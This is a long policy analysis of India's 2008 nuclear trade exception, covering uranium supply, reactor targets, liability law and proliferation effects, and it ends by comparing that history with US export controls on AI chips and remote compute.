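Canada was the first country to stop nuclear trade with India in 1974. In March 2026 its largest uranium company, Cameco, signed what Wadhwa (2026), in *India's Nuclear Energy Autonomy*, calls the biggest uranium contract India has publicly announced. Cameco (2026) estimates the value at C$2.6 billion, or about US$1.9 billion (Anews, *Canadian uranium giant Cameco signs $2.6B supply deal with India*, 2026). The estimate assumes the price at the end of February, US$86.95 a pound, but the contract follows the market, so India may pay more or less.

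The concentrate contains about 8,500 tonnes of uranium. That averages about 940 tonnes a year, roughly half of the 1,800 to 2,000 tonnes India now needs.

The value of the new Kazakh contract is unknown. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China*, reports that Kazatomprom's chief executive told Kazakhstan's president about the contract in November, but gives no price or tonnage. Wadhwa mentions a commitment worth at least half the company's book assets, but this could refer to the 2015 contract that the new one replaced.

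Australia and Uzbekistan may also export uranium to India. Australia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2014 but did not settle the administrative arrangement required for exports until July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Australia agrees to export uranium to India*, 2026). A long-term arrangement with Uzbekistan looked likely in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *India and Uzbekistan eye uranium deal as ties grow*, 2026).

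Wadhwa argues that India now has so many politically distinct suppliers that they could not all fail at once. This is convincing for natural uranium, which India can buy from Canada, Kazakhstan, Russia and others, but much less so for enriched fuel. Russia supplies the fuel for both Tarapur and Kudankulam, and in 2024 it agreed to supply Kudankulam 3 and 4 for their whole working lives. India also relied on one country for both the reactors and their fuel at Tarapur in 1963, but Kudankulam will be far larger.

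### Targets and reactors

Officials had expected the exception to transform the reactor programme. Their target in about 2004 was 20,000 megawatts by 2020. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called this "modest" in 2007 and said international cooperation could double it. The 2009 target was 60,000 megawatts by 2032, most of it from imported reactor types, and it rose to 63,000 in 2011.

In December 2011 the government told parliament that 27,500 megawatts was more realistic, and in March 2018 it lowered the figure to about 22,500 megawatts by 2031.

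In August 2026 India had 8,780 megawatts of nuclear capacity, according to the Press Information Bureau. This was 14 per cent of its 63,000-megawatt target for 2032. Another nine reactors, totalling 7,500 megawatts, were under construction. If India finished all nine and the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor by 2032, it would have about 16,800 megawatts, little more than a quarter of the target. Even this may be optimistic, because the nine apparently include two at Gorakhpur in Haryana, where weak ground had delayed the main construction.

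Eight reactors joined the grid between the exception and December 2026. Six are Indian PHWRs, which account for 2,760 of the 4,760 megawatts added (58 per cent). The other two are Kudankulam 1 and 2, which India had agreed to buy in 1988. The government had given at least its first approval to all eight before September 2008, so none of them was planned because of the exception.

The next Indian reactor, Rajasthan 8, reached first criticality on 30 November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for Indian plant*, 2026), more than fifteen years after construction began. When it enters service, it will raise the Nuclear Power Corporation's capacity to 9,480 megawatts (IANS, *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality*, 2026). Indian reactors will then account for 63 per cent of the growth in capacity since 2008.

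Kudankulam 3 to 6, of 1,000 megawatts each, are the only foreign reactors that India has begun to build since the exception. Work on the first two started in 2017 and on the others in 2021. Russia offered $3.5 billion in export credit at 4 per cent interest for units 3 and 4. India had planned to commission unit 3 in March 2023, but the reactor's first fuel did not arrive until December 2025.

Even these four may not depend entirely on the exception. The World Nuclear Association describes units 3 and 4 as "within the scope of" the 1988 agreement, so Russia might have tried to build them without the exception. But other suppliers had already objected to the first two and would probably have objected more strongly to two more.

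### The 2010 liability law

The main legal obstacle for other foreign companies was a law that India passed two years after the exception. Under the international conventions on nuclear accidents, a plant's operator is liable for the damage and its suppliers generally are not. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and a company can sell a pump or a reactor without risking a claim much larger than the contract. India's contracts for Kudankulam 1 and 2 had also excluded supplier liability. In September 2008 India assured the United States that it would join one of these conventions, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage.

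The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of August 2010 began in the usual way. It made the operator liable for up to ₹15 billion, then about $285 million, and the government liable beyond that, up to a total of about $450 million. But two sections worried suppliers:

- Section 17(b) let an operator that had paid compensation recover money from a supplier if the accident resulted from the supplier's actions, including equipment with "patent or latent defects" or substandard services.
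- Section 46 left other Indian laws in force alongside the Act, so suppliers feared that victims could sue them separately.

The 1984 Bhopal disaster explains much of this. A chemical plant majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide released poisonous gas that killed some 15,000 people and badly injured many more, and many people considered the compensation inadequate. After that, it was politically hard for an Indian parliament to promise foreign companies that they would owe nothing for defective equipment. The promise can also be criticized in principle, because a supplier that can never be liable has less reason to be careful. But suppliers could not insure against a liability with no clear limit.

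The government tried to reassure suppliers without changing the 2010 nuclear liability Act. Rules issued in November 2011 limited an operator's claim against a supplier to the operator's own liability or the value of the contract, whichever was less. In 2015 the government argued that Section 17(b) applied only through the terms of each contract and that victims could claim only under the Act. It also arranged an insurance pool of ₹15 billion. In February 2016 it ratified the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage.

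Under the 2011 rules, an operator could probably recover no more than ₹15 billion from a supplier, a small sum compared with the price of a large reactor. Section 46 was the greater worry because ordinary lawsuits would have no such limit. An official statement about how to read the section did not bind the courts, so suppliers had good reason to remain cautious.

The law held back the Indian programme as well. In early 2016 Indian manufacturers were reluctant to supply parts for the new reactors at Kakrapar and Rajasthan, because the Nuclear Power Corporation refused to protect them from claims.

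### What happened to the French and American projects

France came closest to a sale. In 2009 Areva agreed in outline to build six large EPR reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast. The two sides signed a €7 billion framework agreement for the first two in December 2010, and expected them to open in 2020 and 2021. The French utility EDF later took over the project and in 2016 asked for the protection from liability that suppliers have elsewhere. A further agreement in March 2018 set a target of starting work around the end of that year. Bhuyan (2026), writing in *Explained* in June, still described Jaitapur as a proposed project.

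The American companies made less progress. GE Hitachi planned six reactors at Kovvada in Andhra Pradesh, but in September 2015 it said it would not invest until India's liability rules matched those of other countries. In June 2016, the Department of Atomic Energy ruled out any design not already in use elsewhere, which excluded GE Hitachi's. Westinghouse was meant to build six AP1000 reactors in Gujarat, where the project met protests and delays in acquiring land. In 2016 the Nuclear Power Corporation gave it the Kovvada site instead. The Indian and American governments hoped for a contract by June 2017, but in February 2025 they were still reaffirming their intention to go ahead.

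Liability was clearly one cause, since GE Hitachi gave it as its reason. It was not an absolute barrier, because Russia was willing to build under the same law. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, which was also lending India much of the money, and in 2014 India agreed to provide liability insurance through a state-owned company. India may have paid Russia to accept the risk. The approved cost of Kudankulam 3 and 4 was ₹397 billion, more than twice that of the first two reactors, and the World Nuclear Association blames liability for this.

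Price was at least as serious a problem at Jaitapur. A 2013 estimate put the first two reactors at about ₹1,200 billion, or roughly ₹350 million per megawatt. That is more than twice the approved cost of the newest Indian PHWRs at Rajasthan (₹164 million per megawatt) and well above that of Kudankulam 3 and 4 (₹199 million). The Indian Express' *Govt pitch to US nuclear mission* (May 2026) says the fear of expensive electricity has stalled Jaitapur, and also mentions Areva's financial troubles.

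### The SHANTI Act and the new target

In December 2025 the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act replaced India's liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which had reserved nuclear power for the state. The new act lets private companies build, own and operate nuclear power stations, and India's foreign secretary says it also permits foreign direct investment.

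The Indian Express reports that the SHANTI Act has addressed suppliers' concerns about liability. Maria Korsnick, who heads the American nuclear industry's lobby group and led a delegation to India in May 2026, was more cautious. In Sudheer Pal Singh's *US nuclear industry to closely follow SHANTI Act implementation in India*, she called the Act a major step that brought India closer to international norms, but said companies would look carefully at "contract terms, recourse, insurance, and dispute resolution". Recourse is an operator's right to claim from its suppliers, so the companies evidently did not think the Act had settled the question of supplier liability.

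The United States had been removing its own restrictions. In January 2025, more than sixteen years after the NSG waiver, the Commerce Department took the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and the state company Indian Rare Earths off its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special licences for American goods. The following month, the two governments agreed to move forward with plans for American-designed reactors in India.

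India does not appear to have signed a contract for another foreign reactor by the start of December 2026. In September Rosatom offered small reactors and larger ones of 1,200 megawatts (Hindustan Times' *Russia’s Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India’s 100 GW nuclear goal* (2026)). Later that month, Indian and French officials were still discussing the EPR, according to IANS's *India, France double down on power sector cooperation* (2026). In October, World Nuclear News' *NPCIL signs MoU for Gujarat nuclear power projects* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Power Corporation had signed a memorandum with Gujarat's state electricity company, but the memorandum only commits the two to look for sites.

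The lack of contracts after a year suggests that the old liability law was not the only obstacle to reactor sales. It does not show that the Act has failed, because a year is a short time to negotiate a reactor sale.

In February 2025 the finance minister raised the target again, to 100,000 megawatts by 2047. To reach it, India would have to add more than 4,000 megawatts a year, almost as much as it added in all of the eighteen years after the exception. Nuclear power supplied only about 2.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023.

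### Did imports displace the Indian programme?

Imported fuel clearly helped the Indian programme, and most of it went into reactors that India had built itself. If the nine PHWRs using foreign uranium ran at 80 per cent of capacity, they would generate about 13.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly as much as all of India's PHWRs produced in 2007–08.

The effect of imported reactors is less clear. India began building Rajasthan 8 in September 2011 and did not begin another PHWR until March 2026, when it poured the first concrete for Kaiga 5 and 6. All four power reactors it began building in between were Russian. Imported reactors therefore seem to have displaced PHWRs, and the 2009 plan assigned only 7,000 of its 60,000 megawatts to new PHWRs.

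But imports were probably not the main reason for the gap. The four PHWRs that India had started by 2011 were running years late, and Gorakhpur, the next site, had bad soil. Russian credit also covered much of the cost of Kudankulam, so the plant took less money from Indian projects than its price suggests. In 2017, when few people still expected the Western reactors to arrive soon, the cabinet approved ten more PHWRs as a "fully homegrown initiative". Construction of the first began almost nine years later. If foreign competition had been holding the programme back, work should have begun much sooner.

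Hopes of imports may still have slowed India somewhat, because planners who expected 40,000 megawatts from abroad had less reason to hurry orders at home. According to The Indian Express, Indian officials now worry, among other things, that importing large reactors could stunt Indian design and manufacturing. They intend to keep the PHWR as the mainstay and are looking abroad more for capital than for technology.

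The first private investment may also go into Indian designs. By October 2025 six Indian companies had responded to the Nuclear Power Corporation's invitation to finance small reactors, which it plans to base on the 220-megawatt PHWR that India has been building since the 1980s.

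## Did the exception weaken the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons?

The exception weakened the rule that a country must open all its nuclear material to inspectors before it can buy a reactor. The damage has so far been smaller than critics predicted. There is no clear sign that India has used imported uranium to speed up its weapons programme, and China is the only supplier to have sold reactors to another country outside the NPT. The NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, but its members still disagree about whether to let India join.

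### Did imports free Indian uranium for bombs?

India's nuclear weapons and power stations had drawn on the same small supply of uranium, so critics expected imported fuel for the power stations to free more Indian uranium for weapons. The physicist R. Rajaraman lists this objection in the Belfer Center's *The India-US Nuclear Deal*, along with damage to the NPT and a faster arms race in South Asia. K. Subrahmanyam, who had headed India's National Security Advisory Board, considered the same effect a good reason to accept the deal. He wanted India to classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons grade plutonium production".

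*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues 2006), published while Congress was debating the deal, calculates how much uranium this might free. The figures in the table come from the version of the calculation in *Gauging U.S.-Indian Strategic Cooperation* (Sokolski 2007).

| Indian uranium | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Needed by power reactors in 2006 | 430 |
| Needed by CIRUS and Dhruva, which made plutonium for weapons | 35 |
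| Needed by the enrichment plant | 10 |
| Total needed | 475 |
| Produced | Less than 300 |
| Demand that imports could take over | About 300 |
| Production if a new mine opened at Nalgonda, in southern India | 450–500 |
| Surplus after 2014, with the new mine and imports | 75–125 |

India could turn such a surplus into weapon-grade plutonium by replacing the fuel in an uninspected power reactor much more often than usual. A 220-megawatt PHWR run this way could make 150–200 kilograms a year, while CIRUS and Dhruva together made at most about 32. But the PHWR would use an extra 190 tonnes of uranium. India could reduce that to about 130 tonnes by recovering uranium from the discharged fuel and reusing it in its other reactors.

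Mian and colleagues concluded that India might make 60–100 kilograms a year by running part of one reactor like this. At their figure of 5 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for 12 to 20 more bombs a year. They warned that the refuelling machines might not be able to work that fast.

In *Atoms for War*, Tellis (2006) argued that India did not want the largest possible arsenal, though it had enough uranium for one. He estimated that it was separating 24–40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could. India had 78,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground. If it used a quarter of the core of each of its eight uninspected power reactors to make plutonium for weapons, it could produce enough for more than 2,000 weapons, and all its reactors together would need at most 35,690 tonnes of uranium over their remaining lives. Tellis therefore saw India's uranium shortage as a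 temporary problem of mining and milling, which India was already correcting.

Tellis counted uranium in the ground, while Mian and colleagues counted what India could produce each year. The annual figure is the better guide to how fast an arsenal can grow, because India cannot use ore that it has not mined and milled. The shortage has also lasted much longer than Tellis expected, since India still imports most of its uranium. But he was right that it did not constrain the existing weapons programme. The CIRUS and Dhruva reactors needed only 35 tonnes a year, which India could supply by giving its power stations less than they needed. Uranium would have limited only a much bigger programme that also used power reactors.

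The predicted surplus also depended on the mine at Nalgonda, which has not opened. India probably produced only about 385 tonnes of uranium in 2015, and the calculation implies that the uninspected reactors, the weapons programme and the enrichment plant would need about 375 tonnes. If both figures are right, India had almost no uranium left that year to make extra plutonium.

### How much has the arsenal grown?

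India has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2012, when *New Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen and Norris, 2012) estimated it at 80–100 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170.

This growth does not require any plutonium from power reactors. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the figure in The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026), the 90–110 added warheads would contain 360–440 kilograms of plutonium. The Dhruva reactor could have produced 280–350 kilograms in 14 years, at the 20–25 kilograms a year that Mian and colleagues expected. India could have taken the rest from plutonium it already had.

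Estimates of India's plutonium also show no sudden increase. In 2006 Mian and colleagues put the weapon-grade stock at about 500 kilograms. At the production rates they expected from the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors, the stock would have passed 900 kilograms by the start of 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose figures SIPRI publishes, instead estimates 730 kilograms, plus or minus 170. The comparison is rough because the 2006 estimate assumed that the reactors ran at full power whenever they were available.

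These figures cannot rule out secret production. IPFM's *Countries* attributes all of India's weapon-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva, so its total would miss anything made in an uninspected power reactor. The plutonium and warhead estimates are also hard to reconcile. At 4 kilograms each, 190 warheads would need 760 kilograms, slightly more than IPFM's central estimate, yet The Week reports that India has probably not put all its military plutonium into weapons. India may have more plutonium than the central estimate, use less in each warhead, or have fewer warheads. The SIPRI count includes about 26 warheads that India might have made for additional missiles, some of which are not yet in service.

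Some much higher estimates of India's potential arsenal include plutonium from power-reactor fuel. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a figure of 2,000 warheads, which the Carnegie Endowment traced partly to plutonium still inside used fuel. India would have to reprocess that fuel before it could use the plutonium. The panel estimates that India has already separated about 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards, plus or minus 6 tonnes. Bomb designers can use reactor-grade plutonium, and one of India's 1998 tests reportedly used it, but India intends this stock for breeder reactors.

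Mian and colleagues estimated that the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor could make about 135 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, at least four times what CIRUS and Dhruva produced together. India cannot recover any of this plutonium until it opens the reactor's reprocessing plant, due in December 2029. The exception did not create this possibility, because India would have kept the reactor outside safeguards anyway, but the United States missed a chance to limit it. Kakodkar had said that the breeder programme "just cannot be put on the civilian list", partly because the nuclear deterrent needed it, and Washington accepted this.

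### Did supplying India break the NPT?

Article I of the NPT bars the recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping any other state make nuclear weapons. Sokolski, who headed an American non-proliferation group, argued that the United States could not sell India reactor fuel unless it was sure the sale would not indirectly increase India's weapons production. He wanted annual monitoring and, ideally, an Indian promise not to raise production.

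Tellis replied that the treaty allows trade with inspected plants, even in countries that keep other plants closed to inspectors. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his argument, the critics' reading would forbid all trade with India, since any profit could free money for weapons.

Not every indirect benefit to India's weapons programme should count as help. But uranium was scarce in India, and both bombs and power stations needed it, so importing fuel for power stations left more domestic uranium available for bombs. Selling uranium to India therefore comes much closer to helping its weapons programme than buying Indian textiles does. The sales were probably legal, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require suppliers to offset the resources they free, but critics of the exception had identified a real benefit to the weapons programme.

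### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan has nuclear weapons, refuses to join the NPT and wanted the terms India was getting. President Bush turned Pakistan down when he visited Islamabad in March 2006, saying the two countries had different needs and histories. The history he meant included A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

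Before the waiver, China argued that the NSG should word any exception for India so that Pakistan could benefit too. The United States and its supporters got an exception for India alone, but China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan.

| Chinese-built reactors in Pakistan | Size of each | Construction began | Joined the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | About 300 megawatts | 1993 | 2000 |
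| Chashma 2 | About 300 megawatts | 2005 | 2011 |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | About 300 megawatts | 2011 | 2016 and 2017 |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | About 1,100 megawatts | 2015 and 2016 | 2021 and 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | About 1,200 megawatts | 2024 | Under construction |

China joined the NSG in 2004. It had already agreed to build the Chashma 2 reactor in Pakistan, which the group's exception for existing contracts clearly covered. For Chashma 3 and 4, China relied on a broader cooperation agreement with Pakistan that also dated from before it joined. The United States objected that these reactors were new sales and needed a separate exemption. China never asked for one, and the group did not stop the construction.

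The American reading was more convincing, since a general cooperation agreement can cover any number of future reactors. If such old agreements counted, the 1992 rule would hardly restrict a supplier that had signed one. But China did not need the 2008 exception as a precedent for its argument, because Russia had already stretched an old agreement in much the same way at Kudankulam.

The exception probably made China's reactor sales to Pakistan easier to defend politically. The United States could not easily tell Pakistan that full-scope safeguards were essential when it had just persuaded the NSG to drop the requirement for India. Yet China had built reactors in Pakistan before the exception and would probably have continued without it. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they add little directly to Pakistan's weapons programme. Its weapon-grade plutonium comes from four uninspected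 reactors at Khushab.

Pakistan has also used the exception as an argument against arms control. Since 2009 it has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, partly on the ground that the deal with India had worsened the imbalance between the two countries. India's support for that treaty, one of the Hyde Act's conditions, therefore did not require it to limit production while Pakistan prevented the negotiations. Pakistan had a reason to resist the treaty even without the exception, because a ban would have preserved any Indian lead in plutonium.

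### Israel, Iran and North Korea

The Associated Press reported in September 2007 that Israel, which has nuclear weapons but does not acknowledge them, had given the NSG twelve criteria for trade with states outside the NPT. The criteria did not name any country, but Israel presumably hoped to meet them itself. The United States wanted an exception only for India, and Israel's proposal went no further. General criteria would have been easier to defend as fair, but they could have opened nuclear trade to more than one nuclear-armed state outside the NPT.

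The Iranian and North Korean programmes began before the Indian exception, so it cannot explain their origins. Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002 and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, both before Bush and Singh announced their deal in July 2005. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, came before the NSG waiver and followed decades of work on plutonium. Iranian officials have cited India as an example of Western double standards. This shows that the exception was useful to them in argument, but not that it changed Iran's plans.

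A different concern was that friendly countries might acquire the means to make weapons and expect Washington to eventually accept this. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *A Realist Case for Conditioning the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* names Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt as countries that might start producing fissile material on a small scale. It adds that North Korea and Iran would influence such decisions more than India would.

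The 2008 exception did not lead South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey or Egypt to build large enrichment or reprocessing plants. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook lists no significant plants of either kind in those countries. Japan has both kinds, but it planned them long before the deal and began building its large reprocessing plant in 1993. The lists could miss laboratory work or plans on paper, which a government might pursue for years as a hedge before it built anything.

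### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

At a meeting in the Netherlands in June 2011, NSG members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT, keeping the promise that had helped win over the hold-outs in 2008. A buyer also had to comply with its safeguards agreement and accept either an Additional Protocol or, for the time being, a suitable regional arrangement. The regional option mattered to Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants but had not accepted the protocol.

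Indian officials complained that the new rule took back part of their "clean" waiver. The United States, France and Russia assured India that they stood by their agreements with it. India lost little in practice because no supplier had offered it this technology.

The NSG's 2011 rule tightened controls on the technology most useful for making weapons, although critics of the exception had expected the group to become more lenient. The group could therefore still make rules after granting one exception. Enforcing them was harder, as China's later reactors in Pakistan showed, but members had stretched the rules before 2008 too. Russia's fuel sales to Tarapur from 2001 are the clearest example.

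### India's bid to join the group

President Barack Obama announced in November 2010 that the United States would support Indian membership of the NSG. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later.

The members discussed the question in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016 but did not admit either country. China's chief delegate, Wang Qun, said that an applicant had to belong to the NPT. India blamed "one country" for raising procedural obstacles, but other governments reportedly wanted to set common criteria for non-NPT states first, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which had been among the hold-outs in 2008.

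India argued that NPT membership was only one factor the group considered, and it could point to France, which took part from 1975 but did not join the treaty until 1992. China answered that France had been a founder, so no one had needed to admit it. That explains how France got in, but the group still worked for 17 years with a member outside the treaty. France, however, was a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT even before it signed, and India could never join the treaty as one.

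The members also disagreed about procedure. India wanted them to judge its application on its own record, much as they had in 2008. China proposed that they agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. Each procedure favoured one of the two rivals, India and Pakistan, although China's sounds more even-handed. If India joined first, it could use its veto to keep Pakistan out. If the members agreed on criteria first, Pakistan could have a claim to enter at the same time as India.

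In December 2016, Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had recently chaired the group, drafted a compromise. It listed nine commitments for an applicant outside the NPT, including separating civil from military plants, and proposed that a state admitted in this way should not block another non-NPT applicant. India had already met most of the commitments through the 2008 exception, while Pakistan had no comparable separation plan. Pakistan therefore saw the draft as written for India, and the members did not adopt it.

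India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group was still open ten years after the Seoul meeting, although the group had grown from 45 members to 48 since the 2008 waiver. In June 2026 Slovakia described its approach to Indian membership as "constructive" (India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). Australia repeated its strong support the following month (ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans*, 2026).

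India did enter three other export-control groups while its NSG application waited:

- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missiles and drones, admitted it in June 2016.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, admitted it in December 2017.
- The Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, admitted it in January 2018.

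These groups also decide by consensus, but China belongs to none of them. This suggests that India's export controls were good enough for most suppliers and that China's opposition is a large part of what keeps India out of the NSG. China may not be the only obstacle, however, because those groups do not deal mainly with nuclear trade, where India's refusal to join the NPT matters most.

India has lost little trade by being outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since the 2008 waiver already lets it buy reactors and uranium. It mainly lacks a say in later changes to the group's rules, such as the one made in 2011. Membership would also bring some recognition, which may be why India has sought it for so long.

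### Was the old rule fair?

India had objected to the NPT since the 1960s, but Jaswant Singh made the best-known version of the objection after the 1998 tests, when he was a senior adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister. In his Foreign Affairs essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, he argued that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could rely on nuclear weapons and states that could not. He asked why, if deterrence protected Western countries, it should not also protect India, which had a nuclear-armed China on its border.

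The NPT does use the date of a country's first test to decide whether it counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate disarmament, but in 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely without setting a deadline for disarmament. Singh's complaint about this was fair, and many non-nuclear members share it.

The comparison with apartheid is weaker. Black South Africans had no say in the laws that excluded them, while India could choose whether to sign the treaty and faced no penalty under it for staying out. Most countries accepted the treaty's unequal terms because they thought a world with more nuclear states would be more dangerous. The 2008 exception kept the division that Singh had attacked, since it let India trade much like a recognised nuclear-weapon state and left the rules unchanged for almost everyone else.

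The 2008 exception created a new grievance among countries that had given up more than India. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and joined between 1993 and 1994. These countries had to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, while India kept its weapons and gained access to the same reactors and fuel. Kazakhstan, which had more than a thousand of those warheads, now sells uranium to India.

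NPT members also complained, more specifically, that the exception contradicted what they had agreed when they extended the treaty in 1995. That agreement made full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons a "necessary precondition" for new nuclear supply. It was political rather than legally binding, but non-nuclear states had accepted a permanent treaty at the same conference. In 2008, the suppliers waived both conditions for India, which had never signed the treaty. Perkovich (2005), in *Faulty Promises*, recognised early that Washington wanted the world to accept India as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons without India joining the treaty.

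Supporters of the exception answered that India was not going to give up its weapons, so the practical choice was between some inspection and very little. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal partly because it would bring India closer to the non-proliferation system. His view is supported by the rise in inspected reactors, from four in May 2007 to 16 by April 2026. Those 16 had 6,380 megawatts of capacity, according to Business Standard's *Australia to Uzbekistan* (2026), or about 73 per cent of India's nuclear capacity.

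Foreign suppliers provided or helped build five of these reactors, so those five would have been under safeguards anyway. India built the other 11 itself. Eight of them were in the separation plan, and the capacity figure implies that the remaining three are the new 700-megawatt reactors at Kakrapar and Rajasthan. India had not promised in 2006 to put those three under safeguards, but doing so let them use imported uranium.

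The exception did not lower the standard of inspection as far as some had feared, either. Sokolski reported that India wanted inspectors in the additional reactors only while they contained foreign fuel, and that IAEA officials were resisting this because other countries might ask for the same. India eventually accepted safeguards that it cannot end on its own.

More inspection has not led to much more restraint, however. Mian and colleagues expected the separation plan to reduce the plutonium produced each year in uninspected power reactors from about 2,000 kilograms in 2007 to 1,250 after 2014. Even the lower figure is many times what India's weapons programme uses, and the plants that matter most for weapons remain closed to inspectors. According to Kristensen and Korda's yearbook, India has decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants to IAEA inspection. Inspectors can therefore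 check that India's civil imports stay in civil use, but cannot tell how much plutonium the country makes for bombs.

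## Could a state denied frontier compute build its own, as India built its fuel cycle?

A state denied frontier compute could probably make its own AI chips, but matching the leaders would be much harder than building reactors was for India. India had decades to master a reactor that stayed useful, while the best chips and models improve every year. That progress also helps the denied state by steadily reducing the computing power needed for any given capability. China is the best test so far, although it has never been completely cut off.

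### What the United States denies

Compute denial means refusing to let another state buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, or rent large numbers of chips over the internet. The most capable models are also hard to obtain, mainly because the companies that train them keep the parameters private.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the rules. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide, gives the main threshold for control as 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area.

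The controls on chip-making machines date from October 2022, and BIS revised them a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December rules aimed both to delay China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. The NSG's "restraint" on selling enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants had a similar logic, since those plants would have let a buyer do without imports.

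A denied state cannot easily get around these controls by designing a chip and having a Taiwanese factory make it. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their manufacturers use American technology. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required factories abroad to check whom they are making advanced chips for, and to presume that such a chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise.

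### The rules at the end of 2026

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed one US control on China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

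The relaxation covers only chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). In *New AI Chip Export Policy*, the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the new limit allowed chips 13 times more powerful than before. The Council seems to have compared the new limit of 21,000 with the old lower threshold of 1,600. It also thought the conditions would block most sales if officials applied them faithfully and protect very little otherwise.

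In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on rented chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them legally in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

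BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

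| Route to compute | US rule at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips more powerful than the H200, sent to China | Presumption of denial |
| H200 and similar chips, sent from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, with a limit on volume |
| Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules |
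| Chips rented to Chinese companies anywhere | Licence required above 12 million TPP |
| Advanced chips made abroad to a foreign design | Presumed to be under control unless the designer qualifies for an exemption |
| Model parameters | No specific control |

Lawyers dispute BIS's claim in the November rule that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that a service providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the power to prohibit such rentals, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable.

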